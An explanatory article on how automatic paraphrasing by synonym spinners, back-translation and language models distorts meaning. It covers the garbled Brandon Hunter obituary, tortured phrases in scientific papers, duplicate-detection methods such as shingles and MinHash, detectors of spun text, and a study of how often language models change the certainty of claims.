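# How automatic paraphrasing changes meaning, and how to detect it

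## What a paraphrasing pipeline is and what it should preserve

In September 2023, MSN carried an obituary of a former NBA player under the headline "Brandon Hunter useless at 42". The headline was a reworded copy of another site's "Brandon Hunter dead at 42", as Charles Seife recounts in Scientific American's *Don’t Blame AI. Plagiarism Is Turning Digital News into Hot Garbage*. Headlines like this reach readers through a paraphrasing pipeline, a system that rewords many texts automatically and passes them on without a person comparing each with its source, so any mistake in the rewording goes straight to the reader. The source is the text that goes into the pipeline, and the rewrite is the text that comes out. Some pipelines use decades-old synonym software, and others use current language models.

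### From source to published rewrite

A pipeline has four steps: collect, reword, check and publish.

News pipelines usually collect articles with a crawler, a program that visits web pages and downloads them. In *Plagiarism-Bot?*, an investigation for the news-rating company NewsGuard, Brewster, Wang and Palmer (2023) identified 37 sites that used chatbots to rewrite articles from outlets such as CNN, Reuters and The New York Times without credit. Filippo Menczer, a computer scientist who looked at the findings, guessed that the operators choose target outlets and hire programmers to build a crawler. Other pipelines need no crawler, because the operator already holds the texts in an archive or receives them through a licensed feed.

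Text can be reworded in several ways. A spinner is software that rewords a text, usually by swapping synonyms, so that it no longer matches the original. Back-translation translates the text into another language and back to produce new wording. A language model rewords according to an instruction, and the result depends heavily on what that instruction says. When a NewsGuard analyst tested this on a New York Times article, he or she asked ChatGPT to make the piece "more SEO friendly and captivating" and did not mention keeping the facts. SEO, or search engine optimization, means writing so that search engines rank a page higher. In a similar test for Gizmodo's *Content Farms Are Using AI Chatbots to Plagiarize News Outlets*, Google's chatbot Bard shortened a news story to 258 words. Rewording often involves cutting, and omitting a qualification can change a story as much as using a wrong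 word.

At the checking step, an operator could compare the meaning of the paraphrase with that of the original. Many pipelines have no such comparison, and some appear to have no check at all. All 37 sites that NewsGuard found had published at least one article containing a chatbot's error message. One of them, TopGolf.kr, ran a headline that began "Rewriting Andy Cohen's Title", which anyone reading the headlines would have noticed. A dozen of its articles with such messages were still online when NewsGuard finished its investigation. But NewsGuard found the sites through these messages, so its sample consists of careless operators and doesn't show how thoroughly others check.

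The last step sends the rewrite to a website, an app or a database. From there another pipeline may collect it as a source.

### Duplicate detection and the reward for new wording

Search engines and other large collections of text filter out duplicates, which gives operators who copy news a reason to reword it. In *He's found 15 000+ fake AI news sites* (Jordaan, 2026), Jean-Marc Manach, a French investigative journalist who tracks AI-generated news sites, said that some of the sites' articles were paraphrases of real journalists' work, made to avoid accusations of "duplicate content".

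The standard way to find duplicates is to compare overlapping sequences of words, known as shingles. An online textbook from Stanford University illustrates them with the text "a rose is a rose is a rose". Reading it four words at a time gives "a rose is a" twice, "rose is a rose" twice and "is a rose is" once, and a repeated shingle counts only once. Two documents are near duplicates if their sets of shingles are nearly the same. The usual measure is the Jaccard coefficient, the number of shingles the documents share divided by the number of different shingles in both together:

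J(A, B) = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

Identical texts score 1, and texts with no shingle in common score 0. Lecture notes from Princeton University add a second measure, containment, which divides the number of shared shingles by the number in the first document alone. It is suited to detecting when someone has pasted a short text into a long one.

Comparing every pair of documents in a large collection would take too long, so most systems estimate the coefficient with a method called MinHash. A hash function turns each shingle into a number that looks random, and the program keeps only the smallest number for each document. The chance that two documents have the same smallest number equals their Jaccard coefficient, so the share of matches across many hash functions gives an estimate. *SomaliWeb v1* (2026), which describes a cleaned collection of Somali web text, used three-word shingles and 64 hash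 functions, which gives a standard error of about 0.06 for two documents whose true overlap is 0.5. It then calculated the exact coefficient for each candidate pair, treated pairs at 0.80 or more as duplicates, and kept the longest document in each group. The same method is common in plagiarism detection, according to *Wiki Dumps to Training Corpora* (2026), a paper on preparing Wikipedia text in South Slavic languages.

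None of this arithmetic involves meaning. As an invented example, take the source sentence "The inspectors found no mould in the nursery" and two rewrites:

- "No mould turned up when officials checked the nursery."
- "Officials fined the nursery after finding mould."

The first is faithful and the second is false and damaging, but both score 0 because neither shares a three-word shingle with the source. The score can also be high when the meaning has changed. Suppose the sentence appears in a 500-word article with 498 different three-word shingles, and a program deletes only the word "no". The deletion removes three shingles and creates two new ones, so the two versions share 495 shingles out of 500 and score 0.99. A detector would treat them as the same document, although the deletion turns a sentence that cleared the nursery into an accusation against it.

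A pipeline built only to produce new wording can easily damage meaning. If the developer scores each rewrite only by how little it overlaps with its source, nonsense or an article about something else can score as well as a careful paraphrase. The meaning then survives only as far as the rewording method happens to preserve it. To protect it, the developer has to add a separate measure of meaning, and a good one is difficult to find.

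Detection no longer relies only on overlapping word sequences. *FindMyText* (2026) compared methods for finding copied passages in web collections, including one that uses embeddings, lists of numbers that a model assigns to texts so that related texts have similar lists. Commercial tools have been less reliable on reworded text. In 2023, Brewster and colleagues gave Grammarly's plagiarism checker 43 rewritten articles, and it failed to find the original for 34 of them. Grammarly replied that the tool detects text taken verbatim.

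Rewording copied text does not make it legitimate. Google's *What web creators should know about our March 2024 core update* (2024) defines "scaled content abuse" as generating many pages mainly to manipulate search rankings, whether people or software produce them. Search Engine Roundtable, a website on the search industry, quotes a Google help page that gives as an example scraped content put through "automated transformations like synonymizing, translating" when the result has little value for users.

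### Who uses pipelines, and how many content farms there are

Copied news is the most visible use of paraphrasing pipelines, but many operators are not trying to disguise copied text. News platforms and apps generate their own headlines and summaries for other publishers' stories. Hospitals, public authorities and educational publishers simplify documents for patients, children or language learners. AI developers reword web pages to get more or cleaner text for training their models. These operators want to keep the meaning intact, but a system that rewords thousands of texts a day produces far more than its staff can compare with the originals by hand.

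Counts of AI-generated news sites give some idea of the scale of the first use. NewsGuard (2026) reported in March 2026 that it had identified 3,006 "AI content farms", more than twice as many as a year earlier, with 300 to 500 new ones appearing each month. Jordaan reports that the figure had reached 3,749 by July. This increase of 743 in four months is smaller than the March rate would suggest, although the July article does not give the date of NewsGuard's count. Manach's figures are much higher, with 15,000 sites in French, about 1,500 in English and more than 200 in German. The two lists follow different rules, so one cannot simply add them together.

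Neither figure counts paraphrasing pipelines. To enter NewsGuard's list, a site must publish a substantial share of AI-produced content, fail to disclose this clearly, and look to an average reader like the work of human journalists. *Tracking AI-enabled Misinformation*, the company's public tracker by Sadeghi, Dimitriadis and colleagues, also requires strong evidence that the content appears without significant human oversight. A site can meet all of these conditions without rewording any source. The trade publication Press Gazette describes the articles on the sites Manach had found by 2025 as either plagiarised or made up.

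The closest figure to a proportion comes from early in Manach's work. In May 2024, he and his students found that at least 25% of about 75 sites consisted of plagiarised news articles. The sample is small, old and from one country, and it includes articles translated from foreign outlets as well as paraphrases. But individual operations can be very large. More than 40 French media organisations took legal action against one site that, according to Manach, plagiarised some 6,000 articles a day.

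Large publishers of AI text are equally hard to classify from outside. *How Three Brothers Built an AI Slop Empire* (Harrison Dupré and Christian, 2026) describes Brown Brothers Media, a company that buys established publications and fills their websites with many thousands of AI-generated articles a month. The article's accusations against the company include plagiarism, but the number of AI articles does not show how many began as someone else's text. The company stopped publishing later in September 2026, at least temporarily, according to *That Company That Buys Struggling News Sites* (Harrison Dupré and Christian, 2026).

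### What counts as a paraphrase

In everyday use, a paraphrase is a text that has the same meaning as another in different words, but definitions differ on how close the meanings must be. *What Is a Paraphrase?* (Bhagat and Hovy, 2013) contrasts two of them. The logical definition requires strict equivalence, so each text must be true whenever the other is. Linguists mostly accept approximate equivalence, because they doubt that two different wordings ever mean exactly the same thing. Bhagat and Hovy take the broad view and call approximately equivalent texts "quasi-paraphrases".

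They acknowledge that their broad definition ignores differences in the speaker's evaluation, in connotation (the associations a word carries) and in modality, which covers words such as "may" and "must". It therefore counts "Their buses seat 40 students each" and "their buses cram in 40 students each" as paraphrases, along with a version in which the buses "might accommodate" 40 students. Their 25 kinds of rewording include semantic implication, in which a possible future effect replaces an event, as in the pair "Google is in talks to buy YouTube" and "Google bought YouTube". Another kind, approximate numerical equivalence, turns at least 23 soldiers killed into about 25.

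This is a reasonable choice for a study of how language varies, but a newspaper that printed the second sentence of either pair would have to publish a correction.

The looser sense also affects how people judge rewrites. Bhagat and Hovy applied each kind of change to ten sentences and asked two annotators whether the results were paraphrases. The annotators accepted 85% of the changes from active to passive voice, which often preserve meaning almost perfectly. They also accepted 80% of the changes of modality and 70% of the semantic implications. These samples are too small to rank the operations, since the difference between 85% and 80% is one judgement in twenty. But they do suggest that reviewers who are asked "is this a paraphrase?" will say yes to many rewrites that turn a possibility into a fact.

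Paraphrase collections have the same problem. In a sample of 145 phrase pairs from a well-known Microsoft collection, about 4% of the changes were semantic implications and 2% were approximate numbers. Training or testing software on such a collection can reward changes that a publisher would call errors.

Bhagat and Hovy conclude that the useful kinds of paraphrase probably depend on the application, so the operator of a pipeline has to decide what must stay the same. A workable rule between their two definitions is that the style, sentence structure and most of the vocabulary may change as long as certain parts of the content are preserved.

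### What a rewrite should preserve

For news, health information and other factual text, seven things need protection. The examples in the table are invented.

| What to preserve | Source | Broken rewrite |
|---|---|---|
| Who did what to whom | The tenant sued the landlord over the broken lift. | The landlord sued the tenant over the broken lift. |
| Negation | The mayor did not accept the gift. | The mayor accepted the gift. |
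| Names | Anna Berg chairs the school board. | Anna Mountain chairs the school board. |
| Numbers | Adults may take 2 tablets every 6 hours. | Adults may take 6 tablets every 2 hours. |
| Certainty | The new pipe may have caused the leak. | The new pipe caused the leak. |
| Attribution | Prosecutors say the treasurer took the money. | The treasurer took the money. |
| Attitude to the people described | Mrs Cole is careful with her money. | Mrs Cole is stingy with her money. |

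Legitimate rewording can change most of these, so simply banning changes would not work. A program may turn "Google bought YouTube" into "YouTube was sold to Google", but it has to change both the verb and the order of the names. If it changes only one, the new sentence means that YouTube bought Google. Similarly, replacing a word with its opposite is safe only if the program also adds or removes a "not", and Bhagat and Hovy's annotators accepted just 65% of the rewrites made this way.

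Names are simpler because there is rarely a good reason to reword them. The surname in the table is also the German word for "mountain", so software that treats it as an ordinary word may translate it. A paraphrase should keep a number's units and limits as well as its digits. Rewriting "at least 23" as "about 25" changes the figure and also removes the minimum.

A paraphrase can make a claim sound more or less certain than the original. Changing "contains nuts" to "may contain nuts" makes a food label more dangerous. Readers also need to know whose claim they are reading. If a paraphrase drops the attribution from an accusation, the accusation becomes a statement by the publisher. A paraphrase can also keep a quotation but attribute it to a different speaker.

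Attitude is the hardest to identify precisely, because a paraphrase may keep every fact and still make the person it describes sound worse. Bhagat and Hovy list "slim", "slender" and "skinny" as substitutes for one another, but a person might well take "slim" as a compliment and "skinny" as an insult.

### Harmful and harmless shifts

A meaning shift is any difference in meaning between the source and the rewrite. A reversal is a shift that makes the rewrite mean the opposite of the source, as with the mayor's gift. A certainty distortion is a change in how sure the text sounds, such as "may cause" becoming "causes". Almost every rewrite contains some meaning shift by these definitions, so a pipeline that rejected all of them would publish very little.

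The most serious errors are harmful shifts, meaning changes that could damage a person's reputation, health, money or safety, or mislead readers on a main point. The same kind of edit can be harmless in one text and harmful in another. Bhagat and Hovy's list allows "this weekend" to become "this Saturday", which is unlikely to matter in a note about a visiting friend. In a notice about a Sunday court hearing, the same change could make someone miss the hearing and lose the case. Rounding 32 miles to 30 will not trouble a tourist, but rounding a dose of medicine might hurt a patient. Leaving out the colour of a car in a simplified crime report does no damage unless the police are asking the public to look for that car.

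A shift in meaning can do harm even when nobody believes it. Readers of the Hunter obituary could see that the word "useless" was an error, but it still insulted a man who had just died.

People will disagree over borderline cases. Bhagat and Hovy's two annotators reached a kappa of 0.66 (0 is chance agreement, 1 is perfect) even on the easier question of whether two sentences were paraphrases. Agreement on harm may well be lower, because harm also depends on who the readers are and what they will do with the text. Operators should write down their own definition, with examples from the texts they handle, before anyone starts labelling errors. At least at first, two people should label the same rewrites separately and discuss the cases where they differ.

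All of these judgements compare the rewrite with its source, but the source may be wrong. NewsGuard reports that in October 2025 a content farm called "News 24" falsely claimed that Coca-Cola had threatened to cancel its Super Bowl sponsorship. The company was not a Super Bowl sponsor. A faithful paraphrase of that article would preserve its meaning and still mislead readers. An operator who collects from unknown websites therefore needs to check separately whether the source is true and whether the paraphrase is faithful to it.

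## How synonym swapping and back-translation produce insults and nonsense

A spinner looks up each word or short phrase of the source in a synonym dictionary and replaces it with one of the listed alternatives. But common words have several senses, and an entry can mix replacements for all of them. "Dead" may describe a person or a battery, so its entry might offer both "deceased" and "useless". A simple spinner picks one without working out which sense the sentence needs.

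### Inside a spinner

To learn how these programs work, Zhang, Wang and Voelker (*DSpin*, 2014) bought The Best Spinner, a favourite on search-spam forums, and extracted its dictionary. In August 2013 it held 750,114 synonyms on 92,386 lines, about eight per line. The program first turns an article into a template, replacing "Home", for instance, with {Home|House|Residence|Household}. It then picks one word from the braces for each new version of the article. Users can remove the original word from the choices so that it always changes. Another setting replaces the synonyms with their own synonyms, which takes the text further from its source because a synonym of a synonym need not be a synonym of the original word.

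The manual recommends changing at least one word in four, on the grounds that popular duplicate detectors compare sequences of four words or more. If every fourth word is new, every four-word sequence contains a new word, so the two versions share none. But a 400-word article then needs about 100 swaps.

Suppose that each swap is right 99% of the time and that errors are independent of each other. The chance that an article comes through 100 swaps without a mistake is

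0.99^100 ≈ 0.37

so 63% of articles contain at least one wrong word. At 99.9% per swap, about 90% of articles would be clean. To get 95% of them clean, the spinner could make only about one mistake in 2,000 swaps.

Errors in real texts are not fully independent, since a spinner that gets "game" wrong once may well get it wrong again. For the same overall error rate, this clustering leaves more articles clean and concentrates the errors in the rest. The 99% is also only an assumption, and the Brandon Hunter obituary suggests that some spinners do far worse.

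### The Brandon Hunter obituary, word by word

Hunter, a former forward for the Boston Celtics and Orlando Magic, died on 12 September 2023 after collapsing during a hot yoga session, according to CBS Sports' *Former Celtics and Magic forward Brandon Hunter dies at 42*. The celebrity news site TMZ reported the death the same day in *Ex-NBA Player Brandon Hunter Dead At 42* (2023), and the basketball site TalkBasket.net ran a similar story. The publisher Race Track supplied MSN with a reworded version, signed only "Editor".

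Tangermann's *Microsoft Publishes Garbled AI Article Calling Tragically Deceased NBA Player “Useless”* compared the MSN text with TMZ's, but Scientific American found a closer match at TalkBasket. TalkBasket mentions Hunter's "selection as the 56th overall pick" in the 2003 draft, while MSN has his "choice because the 56th general decide". TMZ's sentence is structured differently. If TalkBasket reworked TMZ's story, as their similarity suggests, MSN's version was at least the second rewording of the same news.

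| Source | MSN version | What the source meant | Where the replacement would fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| dead at 42 | useless at 42 | no longer alive | a dead battery |
| passed away | handed away | died | passing someone the salt |
| 67 games | 67 video games | basketball matches | games on a console |
| 17 points | 17 factors | units of the score | points to consider in a decision |
| in a game | in a recreation | a match | a pastime |
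| overall pick | general decide | position in the draft, counting all rounds | an overall impression; to pick a date |
| as the | because the | in the role of | "as it was raining" |

The last column and the phrase "passed away" are reconstructions, though "passed away" is the only likely source of "handed away". Every replacement in the table would be reasonable in some other sentence. "Useless" and "factors" are the same kind of mistake, but only "useless" insults the man. Checking for insults that aren't in the source, as described later, could have caught the headline but not "67 video games".

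The sentence about the video games contains seven swaps. A reader can follow four of them, which changed "during" to "throughout", "career" to "profession", "played" to "performed" and "against" to "in opposition to". The other three produced "video games", "factors" and "recreation". Three bad errors in seven swaps is a high rate, though journalists quoted the worst sentences. All the numbers stayed the same, so software that compared only the numbers would have found nothing wrong. Hunter did play 67 games, 36 for the Celtics and 31 for the Magic by CBS Sports' count.

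Other articles that MSN carried around the same time garbled names more badly. Scientific American found "Normal Motors" (General Motors) negotiating with the "United Auto Staff" (United Auto Workers). In Race Track's articles, Tangermann found a "Pleasure Taylor" (apparently Joy Taylor) and a "Corridor of Fame" (Hall of Fame). NYU Langone Medical Center had become "Langone Medical Heart".

### What is known about the tool

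Most reports blamed artificial intelligence. Tangermann, writing for Futurism, called the obituary "seemingly AI-generated". Poynter, a journalism institute, quoted that phrase but left out "seemingly" in its own description, which is a small certainty distortion made by a human writer. Boing Boing's *MSN declared former NBA star Brandon Hunter useless at 42* (2023) also called the article AI-generated, and said it read as if it had been through Google Translate half a dozen times. The Independent's *AI article announcing former NBA player’s death brands him ‘useless’* blamed AI in its headline, but its text said that Microsoft, which owns MSN, had not confirmed this.

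Scientific American argued that the program was "probably" an old article spinner and that the real scandal was plagiarism. Microsoft publicly promised better systems for catching inaccurate content "from our partners", which places the origin outside the company but doesn't explain the method. MSN declined to answer the magazine's questions. The two texts, the supplier and the removal of the article are on record, but the program that did the rewording is inferred from its output.

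The obituary was probably paraphrased by a program that replaces single words and leaves the surrounding grammar as it was. It calls Hunter "a extremely regarded" player and "a ahead for the Bobcats", where the source presumably had "a highly regarded" and "a forward". The coach of the men's team became the "males's" coach. Another MSN article had a footballer suffering "an harm", evidently from "an injury". A language model or a modern translation system composes the whole sentence and would rarely put "an" in front of "harm". The obituary's word order also follows TalkBasket's almost exactly. Several tools could have been combined, but nothing in the text suggests that they were.

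MSN had published dozens of such articles in the week before the headline caused an outcry, and nobody there seems to have noticed. MSN removed the obituary that Thursday but, according to Tangermann, kept publishing new articles from Race Track at first. The publisher's remaining posts disappeared later.

### What back-translation loses

A translation system takes account of the whole sentence, so it will usually get "dead at 42" right. Back-translation loses meaning where the two languages make different distinctions. German, for example, uses "Sicherheit" for both safety and security. A report of a safety problem at a factory can go into German and come back as a security problem, which suggests intruders instead of dangerous machinery. Finnish has one pronoun for "he" and "she", so a sentence about a surgeon may return with the wrong one. The German or Finnish sentence lacks a distinction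 that the English one made, so the system has to pick one meaning when it translates back. Each translation is acceptable on its own, so the error can be found only by comparing the final text with the source.

Translation can also replace a fixed expression, which often has an exact meaning, with a loose description. A reader used Google Translate to put a headline from Retraction Watch, a site that tracks withdrawn scientific papers, into German and back. The headline, *Correction to a retraction highlights tortured phrases have been around longer than LLMs* (2026), became a statement that "convoluted language has existed for longer than language models". "Tortured phrases" is a technical term for a particular sign of plagiarism, while "convoluted language" is only a general criticism of style. The translation also lost the "large" in "large language models", which changes the claim because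 simpler language models are decades old. The new headline is grammatical, so an editor who saw only that version would have no reason to suspect an error.

Short texts such as headlines give a translation system little context. Translating a text through several languages in turn adds more chances to lose meaning.

### Tortured phrases in science

Scientific papers contain the largest documented collection of spinner errors. Cabanac, Labbé and Magazinov (2021), in *Tortured phrases*, gave that name to odd expressions that stand in for established terms, such as "flag to clamor" for "signal to noise". Some of their other finds:

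- "counterfeit consciousness" for "artificial intelligence"
- "arbitrary timberland" for "random forest", a statistical method
- "credulous Bayes" for "naïve Bayes", another method
- "subterranean insect province" for "ant colony"

Replacing "signal to noise" with "flag to clamour" destroys its meaning, even though a flag can be a signal and clamour is a kind of noise, because the expression as a whole names a particular comparison. Even a spinner that identified the right sense of every word could still lose that meaning. The only safe treatment is to leave the whole expression unchanged, which requires a list of protected terms for each field.

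Cabanac and his co-authors noticed the first phrases by chance. They then collected more from papers that contained the ones they already had. On 25 May 2021 they searched Dimensions, a large academic search engine, for 30 phrases. The search found 860 articles with at least one of them, according to Pesquisa FAPESP's *Bad translations signal misconduct in scientific articles*, and 31 of these appeared in one journal, *Microprocessors and Microsystems*.

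The three researchers then examined 1,078 articles from that journal and estimated that it had accepted around 500 questionable ones. They reached this figure by taking 389 articles that the journal had accepted within 30 days of submission and adding others still awaiting an issue, not by counting spun papers. The typical time to acceptance had fallen from 161 days in 2018–2020 to 25 days in early 2021, so the estimate is better evidence of careless editing than of rewording. The publisher, Elsevier, later retracted or removed 165 articles.

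When Cabanac and colleagues entered the correct terms into Spinbot, a free online spinner, it returned the tortured versions. It also turned "The road to hell is paved with good intentions" into "The way to damnation is cleared with sincere goals". The researchers had at first suspected advanced language models, but Cabanac has since said that he could not get language models to produce such phrases. In October 2025, the publisher Sage blamed a large language model when it retracted a heart-imaging paper that had come out nine months before ChatGPT. The paper referred to a treatment "diminishing dreariness and mortality", with "dreariness" in place of "morbidity". Sage corrected its retraction notice in January 2026, as Retraction Watch reported.

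Pesquisa FAPESP attributes the phrases to back-translation instead. Given the Spinbot test, spinners better explain most of them, but probably not all. *Fingerprints used to Screen the Scientific Literature* lists the search terms of Cabanac's online detection system, the Problematic Paper Screener, including "European distance" for "Euclidean distance". No thesaurus gives "European" as a synonym for "Euclidean". In Chinese, however, the usual short form of Euclid's name is a character that also stands for Europe, so the phrase was probably translated from Chinese. The author may have written the original in Chinese and not been trying to disguise anything.

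Automatic paraphrasing can expand an abbreviation into the wrong name. One paper in the 2021 study contains a reworked summary of someone else's research that turns convolutional neural networks (CNN) into the "Cable News Network (CNN)" and natural language processing (NLP) into "Neuro-Linguistic Programming", a kind of self-help training. Cabanac and colleagues could not tell whether back-translation or a rewriting tool was responsible. Because the wrong expansions are real names, correctly spelled, a reader from another field might accept them.

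### Detection by phrase list

The screener searches about 130 million papers every week, according to The Conversation's *Problematic Paper Screener* (2025). Its list grew from 30 phrases to 6,545 by February 2025, when *Unveiling tortured phrases in Humanities and Social Sciences* (2025) counted 18,582 documents with at least one match. A year later, the list had passed 8,000 phrases. In October 2026, IOP Publishing retracted nearly 100 conference papers containing such phrases, including "savvy lattices" for "smart grids", as Retraction Watch's *‘Cerebral torment’* (2026) reported.

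A match is only a reason to look more closely. Some listed phrases are ordinary English in another context, so the screener counts "bosom" only if "breast" also appears in the paper, and "surface region" only if "surface area" does. The second pair still matched 38,686 papers, most of which were presumably not spun. To limit false alarms, the main results page, *‘Tortured Phrases’ Detector*, shows only articles with at least five tortured phrases or one obvious one. These make up 3% of the articles with any match. A person then has to read the article, because the software cannot distinguish spun papers from papers that discuss spinning. *From "Arbitrary Timberland" To "Skyline Charts"* (2025) predicts that the screener will flag it because it quotes so many of the phrases.

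Even simple text matching makes mistakes. In *Screening Articles for Tortured Phrases With a Regular Expressions–Based Detector*, Clausse, Cabanac and colleagues wrote a second program based on the same list and ran it on articles from one publisher. Only 58% of the articles flagged by either program were flagged by both. Among the first 200 results they checked by hand, they found 48 false positives and 52 false negatives. The causes included special characters and phrases inside tables or figures, which the new program skipped.

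A list also misses phrases that nobody has noticed yet. *An Audit of Machine Learning Experiments on Software Defect Prediction* (2026) reports two papers with tortured phrases in a sample of 101, which gives a 95% confidence interval of 0.2% to 7% for the share of affected papers. The screener found nine more among the 7,375 papers from the initial literature search. If the sample was representative, even the low end of that interval implies about 15 such papers in the larger set, more than the eleven found, and the true number could be in the hundreds.

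A phrase list takes little effort to add to a pipeline and is worth having, as long as it covers the subject of the text being checked. A list that researchers compiled from computer science papers will not contain "handed away".

### Detection by predicting hidden words

Martel, Lentschat and Labbé (2024), in *Detection of tortured phrases in scientific literature*, used a language model trained on scientific text to find phrases that are not on any list. Their program hides one word at a time, and the model uses the rest of the sentence to estimate how likely each word in its vocabulary is to fill the gap. In "the signal to ___ ratio", "noise" should get a high probability and "clamor" a very low one. The program flags the original word if its probability is below a chosen threshold. Using the word's rank among the model's predictions instead worked about as well.

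Flagging single words produced many false alarms. With the rank method, the program found 80% of the words in tortured phrases, but only 34% of its flags were correct. Results improved when the researchers counted whole noun phrases and flagged any phrase with at least one suspicious word. The program then found 87% of the tortured phrases (recall), and 61% of its flags were correct (precision). At those rates, in a text with 100 tortured phrases, the program would find 87 and raise about 55 false alarms.

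The program's misses included "convoluted neural system", for "convolutional neural network", and its false alarms included "brain tumor". Someone who knows the field still has to check the flags. The test used only 100 hand-labelled sentences from spinner output, where tortured phrases are much more common than in ordinary papers, so the program would have lower precision on mostly clean text.

Martel and colleagues also tested whether the words in a tortured phrase have less similar embeddings than the words in a proper term. The average cosine similarity, which measures how closely two embeddings point in the same direction, was 0.14 for tortured phrases and 0.29 for proper terms. But the individual scores overlapped so much that the team did not consider the measure usable for single phrases.

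### Recognising spun pages

Search engines need to recognise spun pages without necessarily knowing the source. *DSpin* uses the spinner's own dictionary to do this. The program divides each article into words the spinner could have changed and words it could not, because the dictionary has no entry for them. It then compares articles mainly by the second group. In the Hunter obituary, these might include "Celtics", "Milwaukee", "56th" and "2004", which are the same in every version. In a collection of 427,881 pages from wikis overrun by spammers, Zhang and colleagues classified 52% of the English-language content pages as spun.

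The method can find articles with a common origin even if they share hardly any phrases. But it requires a copy of the right dictionary and will work poorly on text from a spinner that changes names. It also doesn't measure how badly the meaning was damaged, since a good rewrite and a bad one may contain the same unchanged words.

A classifier can learn to recognise spun text from examples. In *Identifying Machine-Paraphrased Plagiarism*, Wahle, Ruas and colleagues (2021) trained several classifiers on about 200,000 Wikipedia paragraphs, roughly half of them reworded by SpinBot. The best one reached an F1 score, which combines precision and recall, of 99.7% on new SpinBot text, but the score dropped to 71.6% on text from another spinner, SpinnerChief. The classifier had evidently learned patterns specific to SpinBot more than general signs of rewording. People who read the paragraphs did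 worse, with 78.4% for SpinBot and 65.6% for SpinnerChief, so an editor who sees only the rewrite can't be relied on to notice that software produced it.

Back-translated text is even harder to spot. As a comparison for their journal study, Cabanac and colleagues translated 50 well-written abstracts into Chinese and back, then ran them through a detector of machine-generated text. Only 20% scored 0.9 or higher, and more than half scored below 0.1, as most human writing does.

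### Why fluent errors get through

These methods all examine the wording of the rewrite or compare it with other rewrites, but none of them checks its claims against the source. In the earlier example, the mayor did not accept a gift. A rewrite that says "The mayor accepted the gift" contains no listed phrase, and a model that predicts hidden words would give "accepted" a high probability because mayors often accept gifts. A classifier might detect that software had reworded the sentence, but it would also flag a faithful paraphrase. An unusual but correct sentence can be flagged too, as happened with "brain tumor".

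Clumsy wording is useful evidence that a program has handled a text without understanding it, and a pipeline should reject such output. But a low rate of tortured phrases does not show how many smooth sentences are false. Replacing a spinner with a language model will remove most of these phrases but may leave errors that are harder to see.

Scientific American's Charles Seife found both kinds of error in one claim. When he asked ChatGPT to write an obituary of Hunter from scratch, it produced clean prose about a charity called the Brandon Hunter Foundation, but he could find no official record of it. The one website he found that mentioned the foundation called it a "non-profit employer" that gave children "the hazard to be successful", which looks like spinner output made from a text with the same invention. A detector could flag "employer" for "organisation" and "hazard" for "chance",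 but correcting both words would leave a readable sentence about a charity that apparently never existed.

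## How language models change claims in fluent rewrites

A language model would be very unlikely to write "useless at 42". It builds a rewrite one token at a time (a token is a word or part of a word), and for each position it calculates how probable every possible token is, given everything that comes before:

P(next token | instruction, source, rewrite so far)

The source is about a basketball player who collapsed and died, so a language model is likely to use "dies" or "dead" in the headline and unlikely to use "useless." For the same reason, a model rarely calls a basketball game a recreation.

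But a probable sentence is not always a faithful one. Many sentences could plausibly follow a given source, and some of them make a different claim in equally good English. The result can look like this invented example:

- **Source:** "Two nurses told the inquiry that Dr Hale had warned the hospital about the pump in March. The fault may have contributed to a patient's death. The hospital bought a new pump in June."
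- **Rewrite:** "The hospital warned Dr Hale about the faulty pump in March. The pump caused a patient's death and, after months of delay, forced the hospital to buy a replacement in June."

The rewrite gets all the names and months right and is easier to read than the source, but it contains five errors. It swaps the roles of the doctor and the hospital, so the person who raised the alarm now appears to have ignored it. It changes "may have contributed to" to "caused". It no longer attributes the claim to the nurses. It presents the death as the cause of the purchase, although the source reports them as separate facts. It also adds a delay that the source doesn't mention. A model is likely to add that phrase because it fits the gap between March and June and is common in stories about hospital failures.

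A spinner could make few of these mistakes because it keeps the original sentence structure. A language model can reorganise the whole passage, so it can write natural prose but also change who did what.

### How often a single rewrite changes certainty

*From 'May' to 'Is'* (Belem, Wu and colleagues, 2026) measures one of these errors, certainty distortion. In one example, a chest X-ray report gave a chronic lung disease as one possible explanation for extra space behind the patient's breastbone, but a model's paraphrase stated that the disease was the cause. A doctor who relied on the paraphrase might start treating the patient for the disease too early.

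The researchers used two sets of single sentences. The first contained 397 scientific findings, each paired with a sentence from a news story about the same finding. The second contained 800 sentences from radiology reports, half of them chosen because they included an expression of uncertainty such as "suggests" or "compatible with". Each model paraphrased both the findings and the radiology sentences. It also rewrote the findings as if for The New York Times and simplified the radiology sentences for a patient. The researchers kept the prompts short because most users write short prompts.

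If c(x) is the certainty that a text x expresses, the change in one rewrite is

δ = c(rewrite) − c(source)

and the distortion rate is the share of rewrites for which δ is not zero. The researchers did not try to measure c directly. They had a model judge, gpt-5.4-mini, compare the two texts without being told which was the original. It could answer that one text was clearly or slightly more certain, or that there was no clear difference. The judge made each comparison twice, with the texts in opposite orders, and if the two answers pointed in opposite directions the pair counted as unchanged. In a test with human annotators, the judge came closer to the average human opinion than a typical individual did.

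These are the rates for the five main models:

| Model | Scientific finding, paraphrased | Scientific finding, news style | Radiology sentence, paraphrased | Radiology sentence, simplified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5.4-nano | 37.5% | 44.3% | 25.8% | 12.5% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 48.1% | 74.8% | 29.1% | 20.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 60.2% | 75.3% | 24.3% | 26.8% |
| Qwen3 8B | 43.1% | 57.7% | 31.1% | 18.2% |
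| Llama 3.3 70B | 64.0% | 69.3% | 38.3% | 26.0% |

With 397 sentences, a rate near 50% has a margin of error of about five percentage points, so small differences between models could be due to chance. But even the best model changed the certainty of more than a third of the findings when asked only to paraphrase a sentence.

The 64% rate counts slight changes in certainty the same as clear ones, though many readers would not notice the slight ones. It leaves out errors unrelated to certainty, such as a wrong name. An operator therefore cannot use it to estimate how many rewrites are false or harmful, but it does show that hedges need a separate check.

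### Why claims tend to become stronger

Most of the models strengthened claims 1.5 to 2 times as often as they weakened them, but on the scientific findings, gpt-5.4-nano and Llama 3.3 did both about equally often. On the radiology sentences, gpt-5.4-nano strengthened claims three times as often as it weakened them, while Llama 3.3 weakened claims more often than it strengthened them.

Belem and colleagues compared equally large groups of sentences with low and high certainty. Every model except gpt-5.4-nano strengthened 50 to 75% of the least certain findings but weakened only 20 to 50% of the most certain ones. Claude Haiku and Gemini even strengthened about 20% of the findings that were already confident. Some of the strengthening could occur because very tentative sentences can hardly become more tentative, just as very confident ones can hardly become more confident. But if these limits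 were the only cause, the models would have weakened the most certain findings about as often as they strengthened the least certain ones.

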